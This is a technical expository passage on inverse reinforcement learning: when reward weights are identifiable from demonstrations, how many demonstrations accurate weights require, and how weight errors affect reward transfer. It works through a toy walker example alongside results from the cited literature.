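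We can check this for the walker one action at a time. Stopping has features (0, 0) and ends the walk, so h(mud) = 0. Pushing on then requires u₁ + u₂ = 0. Continuing along the road gives h(road) = 0.5u₁, and taking the long way gives h(start) = u₁. The short cut requires u₁ + 0.5u₂ = h(start) − h(mud) = u₁, so u₂ = 0. Since u₁ + u₂ = 0, u₁ is also 0.

The toll of 0.2 is no longer a possible explanation, because no weights on progress and hazard give stopping a reward of 0.20. The features restrict the possible rewards, as known anchor rewards did for van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut.

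### The kernel test

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an equivalent test that doesn't involve searching for a potential. It uses the curvature matrix, which is the second derivative of the min-max loss in w. The demonstrations affect only the linear part of that loss, so the curvature depends on the model alone:

M(w) = (1/β) Σ_t E[A(s_t,a_t) A(s_t,a_t)ᵀ]

A(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) − Σ_a' π(a'|s) ψ^π(s,a')

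Here π is the softmax policy for w, the expectation is over that policy's trajectories, and A(s,a) compares the feature expectations after action a with their average in that state. For any direction u,

uᵀM(w)u = (1/β) Σ_t E[(u·A(s_t,a_t))²]

This is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if u·ψ^π(s,a) is the same for every action in each state the expert can reach. Moving the weights along u then raises the values of all actions in a given state equally, so the expert's choices don't change. If we call the common value h(s), the recursion for ψ^π becomes the shaping equation above.

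The vectors u for which M(w)u = 0 form the *kernel* of the matrix. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that w and w′ produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when w′ − w lies in the kernel. They also proved that the kernel is the same for every w. This is because the shaping equation contains the features and transitions but not the weights, and a softmax expert takes every action with nonzero probability, so the reachable states are the same for all weights. An analyst can therefore run the test at w = 0, before collecting any demonstrations.

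When the transitions are deterministic and the start is fixed, M(w) is the covariance matrix of the trajectories' feature totals, divided by β. For the walker with β = 1, the matrix at the true weights has diagonal entries 0.242 and 0.426 and off-diagonal entries 0.307. Its determinant is 0.009 both there and at w = 0, so the kernel contains only the zero vector in both cases. Such a small determinant means that one direction is hard to detect with limited data, but it makes no difference with unlimited data.

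### A weight that no log reveals

Suppose we again give the walker a third feature that always equals 1, now called steps, with a true weight of −0.1. Every route takes two steps, so this weight doesn't affect the walker's choices. The third row and column of M(w) are zero, and the kernel consists of all multiples of (0, 0, 1). The matching potential is the number of steps left, which is two at the start, one in the mud or on the road, and zero at the end. The weights on progress and hazard are still identifiable.

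To find the weight on steps, the analyst needs a map whose routes differ in length. Suppose a second map has a gate at the end of the road, and opening it takes one more step, with features (0, 0, 1).

| Route | Feature total, first map | Share of days | Feature total, second map | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut-push | (2, 1.5, 2) | 41% | (2, 1.5, 2) | 42% |
| cut-stop | (1, 0.5, 2) | 27% | (1, 0.5, 2) | 28% |
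| long way | (1, 0, 2) | 32% | (1, 0, 3) | 30% |

On the second map, the log-odds of cut-push against the long way are 0.35, so w₁ + 1.5w₂ − w₃ = 0.35. The first map gave w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.25. Subtracting gives w₃ = −0.1.

The second map alone would not have determined the weights, because it gives only two equations for three unknowns. Its kernel is the line of all multiples of (2, −2, −1). A change in the weights leaves the output of both maps unchanged only if it lies in both kernels. The two kernels are lines that meet only at zero, so together the maps determine the weights uniquely.

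Adding a second environment reveals the weight on the steps feature here because the walk ends. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, warns that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when the horizon is fixed or the episode length is otherwise controlled. In a discounted process that never ends, the discounted total of the steps feature is 1/(1 − γ) for every trajectory on every map, so a second environment of that kind cannot reveal its weight. Results for such processes therefore identify an unrestricted reward only "up to a constant".

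### Two experts who share a reward

Cao and colleagues ask what an analyst can learn from two experts who have the same reward but different discounts or different transitions. For example, a toll of 0.9 with a refund of 1 at the next step doesn't affect the choices of an expert with γ = 0.9, because the discounted refund exactly cancels the toll. An expert with γ = 0.5 values the refund at only 0.5, so the toll would change this expert's choices.

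In general, each expert's policy gives a formula for the shared reward in terms of that expert's unknown values V. Setting the two formulas equal for every state and action gives a system of linear equations in those values. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification can fail when some shaping in the first environment changes the reward in the same way as some shaping in the second, because both experts' behaviour is then also consistent with the changed reward. Cao and colleagues require that this happen only with constants, but they don't provide a practical way to check.

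Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments, and let S be the number of states. For each action, put I − γ₁T¹_a beside I − γ₂T²_a, then stack the results for all the actions. An unrestricted reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

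rank of the stacked matrix = 2S − 1

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix has 2S columns, one for each state's value in each environment, but the required rank is 2S − 1 because the additive constant in the reward cannot be determined. A third expert adds S columns and more rows, which raises the required rank to 3S − 1.

If the two experts differ only in their discounts, the test is simpler. The differences between a chosen action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked together, must have rank S − 1. This condition doesn't depend on how far apart the discounts are.

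For linear rewards, Rolland and colleagues add one column for each of the d features and rows that set the reward equal to w·φ. The weights are identifiable if the resulting matrix has rank 2S + d. If the features can produce a constant reward, the rank is at most 2S + d − 1, and the constant remains unknown.

Some rewards cannot be identified, however many experts we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather and the walker enjoys sunshine. The walker's route doesn't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny days changes none of the walker's choices, whatever the map or discount factor. Rolland and colleagues proved that an unrestricted reward is never identifiable when part of the state evolves by itself, as the weather does here. Such variables are common in economics, and one of their tests used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently.

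| Process | Rank needed | Rank found |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 18 states | 35 | 35 in all 100 trials |
| Firm, 400 states, any reward | 799 | 552 |
| Firm, reward linear in three features | 803 | 803 |

The firm's three features were its output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. A bonus for high productivity alone is not a combination of these features, so the argument about sunshine no longer applies, and the analyst can recover all three weights exactly. This is the best evidence here that using a short list of features can make the weights unique, though the researchers knew their list was correct.

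The rank test needs care when the analyst has only estimated the transitions, because small errors usually make a matrix appear to have full rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2A)·max(γ₁, γ₂), where A is the number of actions and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discounts. This singular value measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. With five actions, discounts of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.03.

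Predicting an expert's behaviour in a new environment does not require uniquely determined weights. It requires only that observing an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a windy grid, where the wind could not be controlled, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough. The reward was still not identifiable, but any reward that fitted all four experts gave an optimal policy under new wind patterns.

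### One expert with a deadline

If an expert has a deadline and the reward stays the same throughout, demonstrations in a single environment may be enough to identify the reward without a second expert. This is because the expert faces a different problem with one step left than with ten, even in the same place. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) compute every change to the reward that would leave such an expert's policy the same. For linear rewards, they keep only the changes that are combinations of the features. Their test for whether a reward can be identified up to a constant takes polynomial time, whereas checking an earlier condition from Cao and colleagues can involve a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the horizon.

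On a 5 by 5 grid with a horizon of 15, where one move in ten did not go as intended, the reward was identifiable up to a constant. It was no longer identifiable when the researchers removed the chance of staying in the same square. An argument by Cao and colleagues about periodic processes explains why. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, someone who has to move to a neighbouring square at every step alternates between black and white. They would collect a bonus for black squares at the same steps on every route, so the bonus would not affect their choices.

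In another version, a wall forced anyone who started in the bottom left corner to walk up the left-hand column, so the rewards there were not identifiable. The researchers then assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station, with one weight for each. Both weights became identifiable in three of the four placements they tried. In those three, the choices made elsewhere on the grid determine the weights, which then determine the rewards in the left-hand column.

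In the fourth placement, an unknown constant could still be added to both weights. On this grid, that happens when the landmarks are in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to 8 in every square, so raising both weights by the same amount changes the reward equally everywhere. The analyst can learn how much more the expert cares about burgers than about charging, but not how much it cares about either.

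If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is worse because every step may have its own reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward that fits. They first look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeps one reward for as long as it can explain the policy, and then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. They also look for the reward that needs the fewest features when the analyst doesn't know the features in advance, a harder problem for which they solve a convex approximation. Choosing the simplest reward does not make the expert's reward identifiable, because the expert's reward may have changed more often than the simplest explanation requires.

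### Differences between actions

A quicker check uses only the immediate features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity to the softmax policy's dependence on differences in value alone, which suggests choosing a reference action a₀ in each state and working with *action-difference features*:

Δφ(s,a) = φ(s,a) − φ(s,a₀)

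EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for a software package, assumes that the analyst has already recovered the differences in reward between actions. If we stack the vectors Δφ(s,a) as the rows of a matrix X, the reward differences are y = Xw. When the columns of X are independent, the only solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Otherwise, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, and adding v to the weights leaves every reward difference unchanged.

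For the walker, the rows of X are (0.5, 0.5) at the start and (1, 1) in the mud. These are parallel, so X has rank 1 and the test fails, even though the weights are identifiable. The missing information comes from the steps that follow. With β = 1, the feature expectations ψ^π differ by (0.60, 1.10) between the two first steps, which is not a multiple of (1, 1).

EconIRL acknowledges that future states can add information in this way, and calls the rank of X a conservative but sufficient check. But future states can also remove information. Suppose a feature for muddy boots equals 1 for the short cut and −1 for either action in the mud, because the walker cleans them there. If this is the only feature, X has full rank because the two first steps differ in it. But the feature sums to zero on every route, so its weight is undetectable. The rank of X is sufficient only when the analyst has recovered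 the reward differences in another way, such as by using known anchor rewards. The kernel test avoids this problem because it uses ψ^π.

When the features ignore the action, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, every Δφ is zero. The weights can then affect a choice only through where each action leads, so their identifiability depends entirely on the dynamics. A weight on being in the mud can be detected because only the short cut leads there, but a weight on being at the start can't be, because the walker begins there every day.

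For a process that never ends and an unrestricted reward that depends only on the state, Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. Constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next step never depends on the expert's action. With deterministic transitions, we can check this by linking every two states that can follow the same state and seeing whether the links connect all the states. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition applies to an unrestricted reward and two experts who differ only in their discounts.

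### When weights should sum to zero

Zhu and colleagues impose their sum-to-zero condition "to ensure the identifiability" of the true weights. The condition helps only when the undetectable direction is the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), as with the landmarks in opposite corners. When people compare pairs of single responses, this direction is undetectable only if the entries of Δφ sum to zero for every pair.

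The condition can't make up for other missing information. Suppose the analyst lists hazard twice by mistake, so the features are progress, hazard and hazard. The undetectable direction is (0, 1, −1), whose entries add up to zero, so the analyst could move any amount of weight from one copy of hazard to the other without breaking the condition.

With the steps feature on the first map, the condition selects a single vector, (0.7, −0.3, −0.4), but the last weight comes from the condition rather than from the walker. The analyst would think the walker was in four times as much of a hurry as they are, and would predict that the walker takes the long way on the second map on 24% of days, when the actual rate is 30%.

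## How many demonstrations accurate weights require

Unlimited demonstrations would determine both of the softmax walker's weights. But a real log covers a limited number of days, so we can't use it to rule out errors in the weights that hardly change the walker's behaviour.

### Measuring an error by its effect on behaviour

Suppose an analyst estimates the weights as ŵ, with error Δ = ŵ − w∗. A simple measure of the error is its length. The table compares two errors of length 0.25 for the walker with β = 1.

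| Estimated weights | Error Δ | Cut-push | Cut-stop | Long-continue | ΔᵀMΔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, −0.30) | none | 41% | 27% | 32% | 0 |
| (0.90, −0.45) | (0.20, −0.15) | 41% | 26% | 33% | 0.00085 |
| (0.85, −0.10) | (0.15, 0.20) | 51% | 24% | 25% | 0.041 |

The first error changes the predicted shares by about one percentage point and the second by up to ten. The last column shows each error weighted by the curvature matrix M at the true weights, the quantity Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use as their squared error. When the error is small, this quantity divided by 2β is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of trajectories, a standard measure of how easy it is to distinguish two distributions using data.

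This norm also assigns zero to errors in directions that can't be estimated from any log, so it is still possible to guarantee that the measured error shrinks as data accumulate. Nor does the norm depend on the units of the features. If the analyst scores hazard from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the error in its weight shrinks tenfold, but the matching diagonal entry of M grows a hundredfold. Because the error is squared, the two changes cancel and the norm stays the same.

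However, the weighted error can be small even when the weights are far from the true ones. The walker's matrix has eigenvalues of 0.654, in the direction (0.60, 0.80), and 0.0136, in the direction (0.80, −0.60), so a squared error in the second direction counts about 1/48 as much as one in the first. Moving half a unit along the second direction from the true weights gives (0.30, 0), which describes a walker who is indifferent to hazard. This walker would take the three routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of days, compared with 41%, 27% and 32% under the true weights. If we know only that the weighted squared error is below ε, the ordinary squared error could be as large as ε/0.0136, or about 74ε.

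### The standard errors of the walker's weights

Let C be the covariance matrix of the trajectories' feature totals. The fitting algorithm stops when the model's expected feature totals equal φ̂, the average in the log. Over n days, this average misses the true expectation μ by a random amount with covariance C/n. A small change Δ in the weights changes the model's expected totals by MΔ, so the error in the weights is roughly Δ = M⁻¹(φ̂ − μ). Its covariance is M⁻¹CM⁻¹/n. If the softmax model is correct and the transitions are deterministic, M = C/β, and so

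Cov(ŵ) ≈ β²C⁻¹/n

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the general form of this result from classical statistics, which also implies that the errors are approximately normal when n is large.

For the walker with β = 1, progress has a variance of 0.242, hazard has a variance of 0.426, and their covariance is 0.307. Inverting the covariance matrix gives a variance per trajectory of 47.9 for the progress weight and 27.2 for the hazard weight. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard errors are √0.0479 ≈ 0.22 and √0.0272 ≈ 0.16. An approximate 95% interval for the progress weight runs from 0.27 to 1.13. To reduce its standard error to 0.05, the analyst needs 47.9/0.05² ≈ 19,000 trajectories, which would take more than fifty years to collect at one walk per day.

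The analyst needs many days of demonstrations to reliably get even the sign of a weight right. The chance of wrongly estimating a positive weight on hazard is about 28% after 100 days and about 3% after 1,000. The errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.96, because an analyst who overestimates the walker's taste for progress can compensate by overestimating the dislike of hazard.

Imitation requires far fewer demonstrations than accurate weights do. The return of a single trajectory has a standard deviation of 0.17 under the true weights, so after 1,000 days the fitted model's expected return differs from the walker's by only about 0.005. This difference doesn't depend on how poorly the worst direction of the weights is estimated, and Abbeel and Ng's bound for imitation contains no eigenvalue of the curvature matrix.

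Watching the walker in a second environment can help more than recording more days in the first. On rainy days, pushing on gains only 0.2 of progress, so the routes hardly differ in progress. With data from rainy days alone, the estimated progress weight has a variance of about 1,000 per trajectory. If half the days are rainy and half are dry, the variance falls to 22.5 for progress and 7.1 for hazard, and 9,000 days are enough for a standard error of 0.05 on the progress weight. Mixing helps because the two kinds of day leave different directions uncertain, and their curvature matrices add up.

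### Why a moderately noisy expert is the most informative

With only three routes, we can solve the log-odds equations for the progress weight directly. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of cut-push, cut-stop and long-continue, with hats for their shares in the log. Then

ŵ₁ = β(log p̂₁ − 3 log p̂₂ + 2 log p̂₃)

variance per trajectory = β²(1/p₁ + 9/p₂ + 4/p₃)

Lowering the temperature β has two opposite effects on this variance. It reduces the factor β², because log-odds are differences in return divided by β, so a given sampling error in the log-odds produces a smaller error in the weights. But it also makes the inferior routes rarer, which increases 1/p₂ and 1/p₃.

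| β | Cut-push | Long-continue | Cut-stop | Variance per trajectory | Days for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 4,250 | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 41% | 32% | 27% | 47.9 | 19,000 |
| 0.16 | 77% | 16% | 6% | 4.3 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 6.0 | 2,400 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 0.0004% | 0.0000002% | 1.7 million | 700 million |

At β = 10, the walker chooses almost at random, so the analyst must detect tiny departures from an even split. At β = 0.02, the walker takes cut-stop about once in 490 million days. The last figure in the table would therefore depend on one or two such days, too few for the large-sample formula to be reliable. In practice, the log would contain only cut-push, and the analyst could only narrow the weights to the same cone as for an optimal walker.

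The best temperature for estimating the progress weight is about 0.16. The other two routes return 0.25 and 0.40 less than cut-push, or roughly 1.6 and 2.5 times this temperature. At this temperature, the walker clearly prefers the best route but still takes the others often enough for the analyst to compare them. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in terms of states: at a high temperature, the expert visits more states, but each choice there reveals less about the reward.

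### Bounds that grow with the number of trajectories

The covariance formula is an approximation for large n, and it doesn't tell us how large n must be. Zhu and colleagues proved what they describe as the first sample-size bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose that transitions are deterministic and that at most N trajectories are possible from any starting state. Their Lemma 6.1 then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

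‖ŵ − w∗‖²_{D+λI} ≤ K² · ( N²(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

γ = exp(−4LB)/2

L bounds the length of the features, B bounds the length of the weights, and K is an unspecified constant. The matrix D averages xxᵀ over all pairs of trajectories, where x is the difference between their feature totals. The small number λ keeps the norm well defined when D has no inverse. Unlike the curvature matrix, D counts every pair of trajectories equally, however rarely the expert takes them.

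The constant γ comes from the smallest probability that a softmax expert can give a trajectory. Every return lies between −LB and LB, so each trajectory has probability at least exp(−2LB)/N, and the product of two such probabilities is at least exp(−4LB)/N². Since the bound divides by γ², the cost of this worst case rises quickly:

| LB | γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0092 | about 11,900 |
| 2 | 0.00017 | about 35.5 million |

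Zhu and colleagues define L as a bound on the features of one action, but the argument about returns requires a bound on the summed features of a whole trajectory. For the walker, this raises L from 1.41 to 2.5. In the proof, they also mistakenly bound the squared length of a vector by a multiple of d + log(1/δ). The vector has entries for every demonstration, so its squared length grows with n. They handle the corresponding step correctly in their proof for pairwise comparisons, and the same method gives the rate stated here.

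With L = 2.5 and B = 0.76, LB is 1.9. Setting K to 1, δ to 0.05 and λ to nearly zero gives a bound of about 740 million/n on the walker's squared error. The covariance formula gives an average squared error of only 4.1/n in the same norm.

The bound is even looser for longer problems. Twenty choices between two actions produce about a million possible trajectories, so N² is about 10¹². Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that N can be much larger than d, and suggest that treating each demonstration as a set of pairwise comparisons might make the bound depend less on N.

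Their Lemma 6.3 replaces N with the number of actions, two in this example. The constant γ is the same, but L only has to bound the features of a single action. However, the lemma bounds the error in the value parameters θ, not in the reward weights.

### A faster rate without visits to every state

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a bound that doesn't involve the number of trajectories or states. Let M be the curvature matrix at the best-fitting weights w∗, which are the true weights if the model is correct. The bound depends on the *effective dimension*

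d∗ = tr(CM⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic, then C = βM and d∗ = βd, the number of features times the temperature. Theorem 4.4 says that once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w∗‖²_M ≤ constant × ( d∗ log(1/δ)/n + B_φ² log²(1/δ)/(λ_min n²) )

Here B_φ bounds the length of the feature totals and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of M. The second term shrinks as 1/n², so it soon becomes negligible. Earlier guarantees for recovering weights required the expert to visit every state with some minimum probability. This one requires only that λ_min be positive, so the expert may avoid parts of the environment as long as its choices reveal every direction of the weights. If some directions are undetectable, the result still holds for the others.

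The proof has four steps:

1. The loss on the log and the loss with unlimited data differ only by the linear term w·(φ̂ − μ). Sampling error therefore tilts the loss but doesn't change its curvature.
2. Because ŵ minimises one loss and w∗ the other, the slope of the unlimited-data loss can't increase by much between them. If g(w) is that slope, Δ·(g(ŵ) − g(w∗)) ≤ Δ·(φ̂ − μ).
3. The third derivative of the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the second, a property called *pseudo-self-concordance*. The curvature near w∗ therefore stays within a factor of e of M, and the left side of the inequality is at least (1 − 1/e)‖Δ‖²_M.
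4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most ‖Δ‖_M times the length of φ̂ − μ in the norm weighted by M⁻¹. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_M leaves ‖Δ‖_M ≤ 1.58‖φ̂ − μ‖_{M⁻¹}. The expected square of the last norm is exactly d∗/n, and a version of Bernstein's inequality for vectors shows that it is rarely much larger.

For the walker with β = 1, d∗ is 2, so the average weighted squared error after 1,000 days is about 0.002. The ordinary squared error averages 0.075, which is the sum of the variances of the two weights. The theorem controls the weighted error well, but an analyst who wants to bound the error in the weights themselves must still divide the theorem's bound by λ_min.

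The small eigenvalue also means that the theorem needs more data before it applies. Step 3 works only if ŵ is close to w∗, which takes about 270,000 days of the walker's log with the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05. From then on, the bound is about 38 times the average error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that holds for every sample size, in which the largest allowed weights determine how much the curvature can change. If the walker's weights have length at most 1, the bound in this version is about 40 times as large.

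The constants are far smaller than those of Zhu and colleagues, but the two results use different norms. The matrix M gives little weight to differences between routes that the expert rarely takes, and these are the cases that make γ so small. For a nearly optimal expert, the exponential factor returns through λ_min when the analyst converts the M-weighted error into an error in the reward weights.

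No method can improve on the 1/n rate. By Theorem 4.5, for any estimator and a large enough n, there is an expert with weights arbitrarily close to a given vector for whom the squared error is at least cβd/n with probability one half. The proof packs at least 8ᵈ weight vectors into a small ellipsoid. They are far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the right one, but they produce behaviour too similar for n trajectories to do so. The constant c is about 0.00014, so the theorem confirms how the error scales with n and d but doesn't give a realistic estimate of its size.

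Fitting a reward doesn't in itself make imitation converge faster. Behavioural cloning also reaches a rate of d/n when the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in d known features, up to the normalising constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when the reward has a short description and the policy does not.

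### What random transitions add

When transitions are random, the feature totals vary with luck as well as with the expert's choices. For a correct model, this adds a second term to the effective dimension:

d∗ = βd + tr(C_luck M⁻¹)

where C_luck is the part of the covariance that comes from transitions. The second term can be much larger than the first. In the choice between the ferry (worth 2 or 0) and the path (worth 1.2), let the worth be a single feature with weight 1, and let β = 1. The walker boards the ferry 45% of the time. The two options differ by only 0.2 in expected worth, so the walker's choices contribute a variance of 0.0099, while the landings contribute 0.45. The effective dimension is therefore 46.5, although there is only one weight to estimate.

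After 1,000 trips, minimising the min-max loss gives a weight with a standard error of about 2.2. Maximising the likelihood, which doesn't use where the ferry lands, gives a standard error of 0.32. This is still large for a weight of 1, but minimising the min-max loss would take 46 times as many trips to match it.

The lower bound stays at βd/n, so the guarantee in Theorem 4.4 no longer matches it, and a smaller error might be possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximizing the likelihood could close this gap when the model is correct, because luck adds nothing to that method's large-sample error. But the likelihood may not be convex, so nobody yet knows whether any method is both statistically optimal and feasible to compute under random transitions, even in small tabular problems.

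### Estimating a set of rewards, or grading one

An analyst studying an optimal expert might try to recover every reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues count an estimate of this set as accurate if every reward in the true set is close to one in the estimate, and vice versa. They prove (Theorem 3.2) that the number of demonstrated choices needed for an accurate estimate grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even in a linear MDP. This holds even if the expert's policy is deterministic and the analyst can ask for the expert's action in any state.

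Grading rewards one at a time is cheaper. The grade is the expert's loss under a proposed reward, and CATY-IRL, the algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues, estimates it in two parts. It explores the environment to estimate the best possible return under that reward, and uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's own return. If the reward is linear, the second part requires only the expert's feature expectations. In a linear MDP with horizon H, the numbers of trajectories needed for an error of at most ε are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

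demonstrations: H³d log(1/δ)/ε²

exploration: H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

Neither depends on the number of states. If the analyst accepts every reward with an estimated loss of at most ε, then with high probability the accepted rewards include every reward that explains the behaviour exactly and none with a true loss above 2ε.

Fewer demonstrations are enough here because the question is easier. For the optimal walker, the loss is 0 under the true weights (0.7, −0.3), 0 under (1, 0) and 0.25 under (0.5, −0.5). With a long enough log, the analyst can reject the third vector, but the first two have the same loss no matter how many days the log covers.

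The number of states matters again if the analyst can't explore. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) study fixed batches of data for finite sets of states. The batch must grow with the number of states and with 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest positive probability that the behaviour that generated the batch reaches a particular state-action pair at a particular step. Their rates for estimating the transitions are the same for an optimal expert and one whose loss lies within a known range. They leave fixed batches in linear MDPs to future work because their measure of coverage doesn't carry over.

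### Pooling several experts

Combining the logs of people with different preferences can also reduce the data needed from each expert. Tran and colleagues consider N people who act in the same environment, each with their own reward, when the reward features are unknown. They put the log-odds of everyone's choices in a table with one row per person and one column per state-action pair. They assume that the table has low rank k, so each person's log-odds are a weighted sum of k shared patterns. After learning these patterns, the analyst can use a person's choices in some states to help predict their choices in states that only others have visited.

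The assumption is about choices rather than rewards, so the analyst can test it on observed behaviour. A linear reward doesn't guarantee that it holds. At β = 1, the walker's log-odds in favour of pushing on in the mud are w₁ + w₂, but the log-odds in favour of the short cut at the start are 0.5w₂ + log(1 + exp(w₁ + w₂)). The second expression isn't linear in the weights, so a group of walkers who differ only in their two weights can need more than two patterns.

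Pooling works only if the combined data expose every error that the low-rank structure allows. Tran and colleagues express this as a requirement that a coverage constant c₀ be positive. Even with many visits to each state, the people who visit it must differ enough from one another to reveal all k patterns there. If everyone who enters the mud has the same tastes, their choices can't show how someone with other tastes would behave in it.

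When c₀ is positive, the error in the table of log-odds shrinks in proportion to √(k/n)/c₀, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how concentrated the data are. If the n observed choices are spread evenly over N people and S states, and the number of actions is fixed, the theorem implies that n must grow with k times the larger of N and S. Fitting each person separately without reward features would require n to grow with N × S. The analyst still needs outside information, such as a known average reward in each state, to turn log-odds into rewards.

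Tran and colleagues tested the coverage condition by deleting data. In some states they removed the people who contributed most to the best-covered pattern, and in others they removed the same number of observations without targeting anyone. As they deleted more data, the error grew, mainly in the targeted pattern. The increase therefore came from losing a particular kind of person rather than from having less data.

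They also compared the method with others in a navigation task, a driving simulator and a simulated recommender system whose users tire of repeated topics. They gave the simulated people preferences over four hidden dimensions. The table shows the correlation between each person's estimated and true rewards in states where that person was never observed, with 128 people and 500 choices each. The separate fits used the same formula for turning choices into rewards.

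| Task | Pooled, low rank | Each person fitted separately | Four groups with one reward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Navigation | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

In another comparison, with between 100 and 10,000 choices per person, the pooled method had the highest correlation in unvisited states at every sample size. The separate fits came close only in the driving task with 10,000 choices, when each person had visited most of the relevant states. Pooling also took less computation, because the slow step runs once per pattern instead of once per person. With 128 people, it was 4 to 13 times as fast as the separate fits.

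These correlations are encouraging, but they don't reflect errors in the scale of the rewards or measure the accuracy of any reward weights. The experiments also used a shortcut that leaves out a nonlinear correction to the log-odds, so the theorem doesn't cover the exact method used. Tran and colleagues found that the shortcut made little difference to the recovered rewards. All their environments were synthetic, and they haven't yet tested the method on people's real choices.

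## What errors in the weights cost when the reward is reused

An error in the weights that hardly changes the walker's behaviour on familiar ground does almost no harm there. It can do much more harm when someone plans with the same weights elsewhere, because the new choices may depend on the combination of weights that the demonstrations left uncertain.

### From an error in the weights to a loss

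Suppose a planner takes the estimated weights ŵ to a new environment and follows π̂, the best policy for them. Let π∗ be the best policy there for the true weights. The planner's loss is

w∗·(μ(π∗) − μ(π̂)) = (w∗ − ŵ)·(μ(π∗) − μ(π̂)) + ŵ·(μ(π∗) − μ(π̂))

≤ (w∗ − ŵ)·(μ(π∗) − μ(π̂))

The last term of the first line is never positive because π̂ is the best policy for ŵ, so we can drop it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss is at most the length of the weight error times the length of the difference in feature expectations.

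For example, a detour might add one unit of progress and three units of hazard to the walker's route. Its true value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the walker would refuse it. Under the weights (0.30, 0), which predict nearly the same mix of routes as the true weights, the detour is worth 0.30, so a planner using them accepts it and loses 0.2. The first bound is 0.5. The product of the two lengths is 1.58, which is looser because it ignores the vectors' directions.

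After 1,000 demonstrations with β = 1, the estimated weights have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.16, and their errors are strongly correlated. The variance of the detour's estimated value is

(47.9 + 9 × 27.2 − 6 × 34.5)/1,000 ≈ 0.086

so its standard error is about 0.29. The estimate comes out positive about 25% of the time, and the planner then chooses the wrong option. By comparison, the estimated gap between cut-push and long-continue has a standard error of only 0.075 and a true value of 0.25. Fewer than one log in 2,000 would get its sign wrong.

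The walker chooses between routes that differ by (1, 1) or (1, 1.5). Both differences lie almost entirely along the direction (0.60, 0.80), where the weights are well estimated from the log. The detour's difference of (1, 3) has a component of about 3 in that direction and about 1 in the poorly estimated direction (0.80, −0.60), but the smaller component contributes 84% of the variance.

The analyst needs about 5,800 dry days to cut the chance of a wrong choice to 5%. Replacing half of the original 1,000 days with rainy ones cuts that chance to 10%.

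The expected loss on the detour is 0.2 × 25% = 0.05. This is almost the worst case for a standard error of 0.29, because each mistake would lose less if the gap were smaller, and mistakes would be rarer if it were larger.

### When recovered rewards transfer

A planner who uses a softmax policy is less sensitive to small weight errors, because a smooth objective is nearly flat around its maximum. If Δ is the weight error and M′ is the curvature matrix in the new environment, the loss, counting the entropy bonus, is approximately ½ΔᵀM′Δ. The old environment's curvature controls how large Δ is likely to be. With 1,000 demonstrations and β = 1, the expected loss is about 0.001 on the walker's usual ground and 0.011 on the single choice about the detour.

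Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general form of this relationship for rewards that can be any table of numbers. They show that the loss lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the true and recovered rewards, measured after removing the part of their difference that is only shaping in the given environment. They call a reward *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if planning with it loses at most ε in each one.

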